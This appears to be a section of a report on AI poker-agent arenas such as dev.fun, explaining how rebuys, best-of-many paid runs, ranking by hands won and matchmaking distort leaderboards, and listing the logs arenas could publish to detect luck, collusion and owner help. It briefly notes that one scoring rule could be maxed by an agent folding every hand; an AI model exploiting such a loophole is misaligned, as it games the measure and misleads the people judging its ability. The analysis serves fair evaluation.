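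dev.fun lets agents that go broke re-enter some competitions, though limits and fees vary. Suppose an agent needs to turn 100 big blinds into 300 to reach a prize. If it breaks even on average and plays until it reaches 300 or goes broke, it has a one-in-three chance. With three entries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. When time is short, an agent whose stack swings widely is more likely to reach 300 than a cautious agent of equal skill. A researcher who counts only the successful entry will overestimate the agent's ability.

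dev.fun's *The benchmark lane* describes a paid contest against a fixed opponent. Each 1,000-hand run costs about $3. Owners can buy as many runs as they like, and only the best one counts. The table shows the expected best score for an agent with a true win rate of zero, again assuming a standard deviation of 100 bb per 100 hands.

| Runs | Cost | Expected best score (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | 0 |
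| 5 | $15 | +37 |
| 20 | $60 | +59 |
| 100 | $300 | +79 |

An agent with a true win rate of 30 bb/100 that plays one run will usually rank below a break-even agent whose owner bought 20 runs. Publishing the average of all runs would remove the advantage of buying more. dev.fun limits each owner to one prize, which prevents one person from taking several places, but owners can still buy more runs to improve their score.

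The two-player ladder has stronger safeguards. It uses duplicate dealing, and agents need 20,000 hands to qualify for prizes. Even with ordinary dealing, that many hands would reduce the margin of error to about ±14 bb/100. But if owners replace versions that start badly, the versions that reach 20,000 hands will still have had better luck than average. The ladder also matches agents of similar skill, so two agents' raw win rates aren't comparable if they faced different opponents.

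Some dev.fun seasons rank agents by chips and others by the number of hands won. The two methods can give opposite results. In Ohanian's six-model experiment, DeepSeek won the most hands but had the worst overall result. An agent that wins 2 big blinds in each of ten hands and loses 30 in the eleventh is down 10 big blinds. Ranking by hands won therefore rewards agents for contesting many small pots and for playing more hands than others.

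In the mode where dev.fun chooses the opponent, an agent's score is the number of hands it completes divided by the target number, according to the guide. As described, an agent could get full marks by folding every hand. The top agent also becomes the next opponent from time to time, so any chip results from different periods could come from play against different opponents.

### A tournament for builders

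Some events test the people who build agents as much as the agents. In November 2026, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Sequoia and the trading firm Citadel Securities hosted a regional round of No Limit, a student tournament. Sreedhar (2026) reports in *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* that participants had 60 minutes to build a bot for a poker variant they had never seen. The bots then played 10,000 simulated games against one another.

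The top five teams from each of three regional rounds qualified for a final in San Francisco on 15 November, with a grand prize of $100,000. A news search found no result for the final.

An unfamiliar variant makes it harder to win with a ready-made poker program, but preparation still mattered. One competitor, Juliana Li, had directed AI agents to research poker bots before the event. She told Sreedhar that people could do well without knowing how to play poker. A bot might win because of the students' ideas, their preparation, the coding model they used or some combination of these. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues have language models build the bots themselves. An organiser could measure what people contribute by giving the same model the same 60 minutes with and without a student directing it.

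### What an arena should publish

Researchers need records of how the agents played, who controlled them and which results are missing, because a leaderboard and a selection of interesting hands don't provide enough information for research.

| Record | What it allows researchers to do |
|---|---|
| Every action in order, with all cards, stacks, seats and the button | Measure playing style, correct for luck and look for collusion |
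| Model version, prompt, settings and a fingerprint of the code, with the date of every change | Identify which program played each hand |
| Calls to models, solvers and websites, and messages from the owner | Separate an agent's own decisions from outside help |
| An anonymous owner code for every agent, including unranked ones | Check whether one owner had several seats at a table |
| All entries, rebuys and abandoned runs | Correct for quitting and for best-run scores |
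| Matchmaking rules, prize rules and the standings during play | Determine which opponents an agent faced and what it could gain by taking risks |
| Timeouts and other forced actions | Separate an agent's choices from technical failures |
| The method used to select any sample | Judge whether the sample represents the field |

The public archive of 500 dev.fun hands contains every player's cards and final result but not the order of the bets or the position of the button. A researcher can see who won each pot, but not whether the winner bluffed or anyone went easy on another player. Fuller releases are practical, since *AgentTexasPoker Simulation Logs*, published to accompany a research manuscript, provides the complete logs in a separate archive for each run.

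Owners competing for prizes have good reason to keep their prompts and code secret. An arena could publish them after the season, or publish only the fingerprints and give researchers confidential access to the rest. It could also route all calls to language models through its own server to record which model each agent requested. Even then, a human owner could advise an agent through any outside website it was allowed to read.
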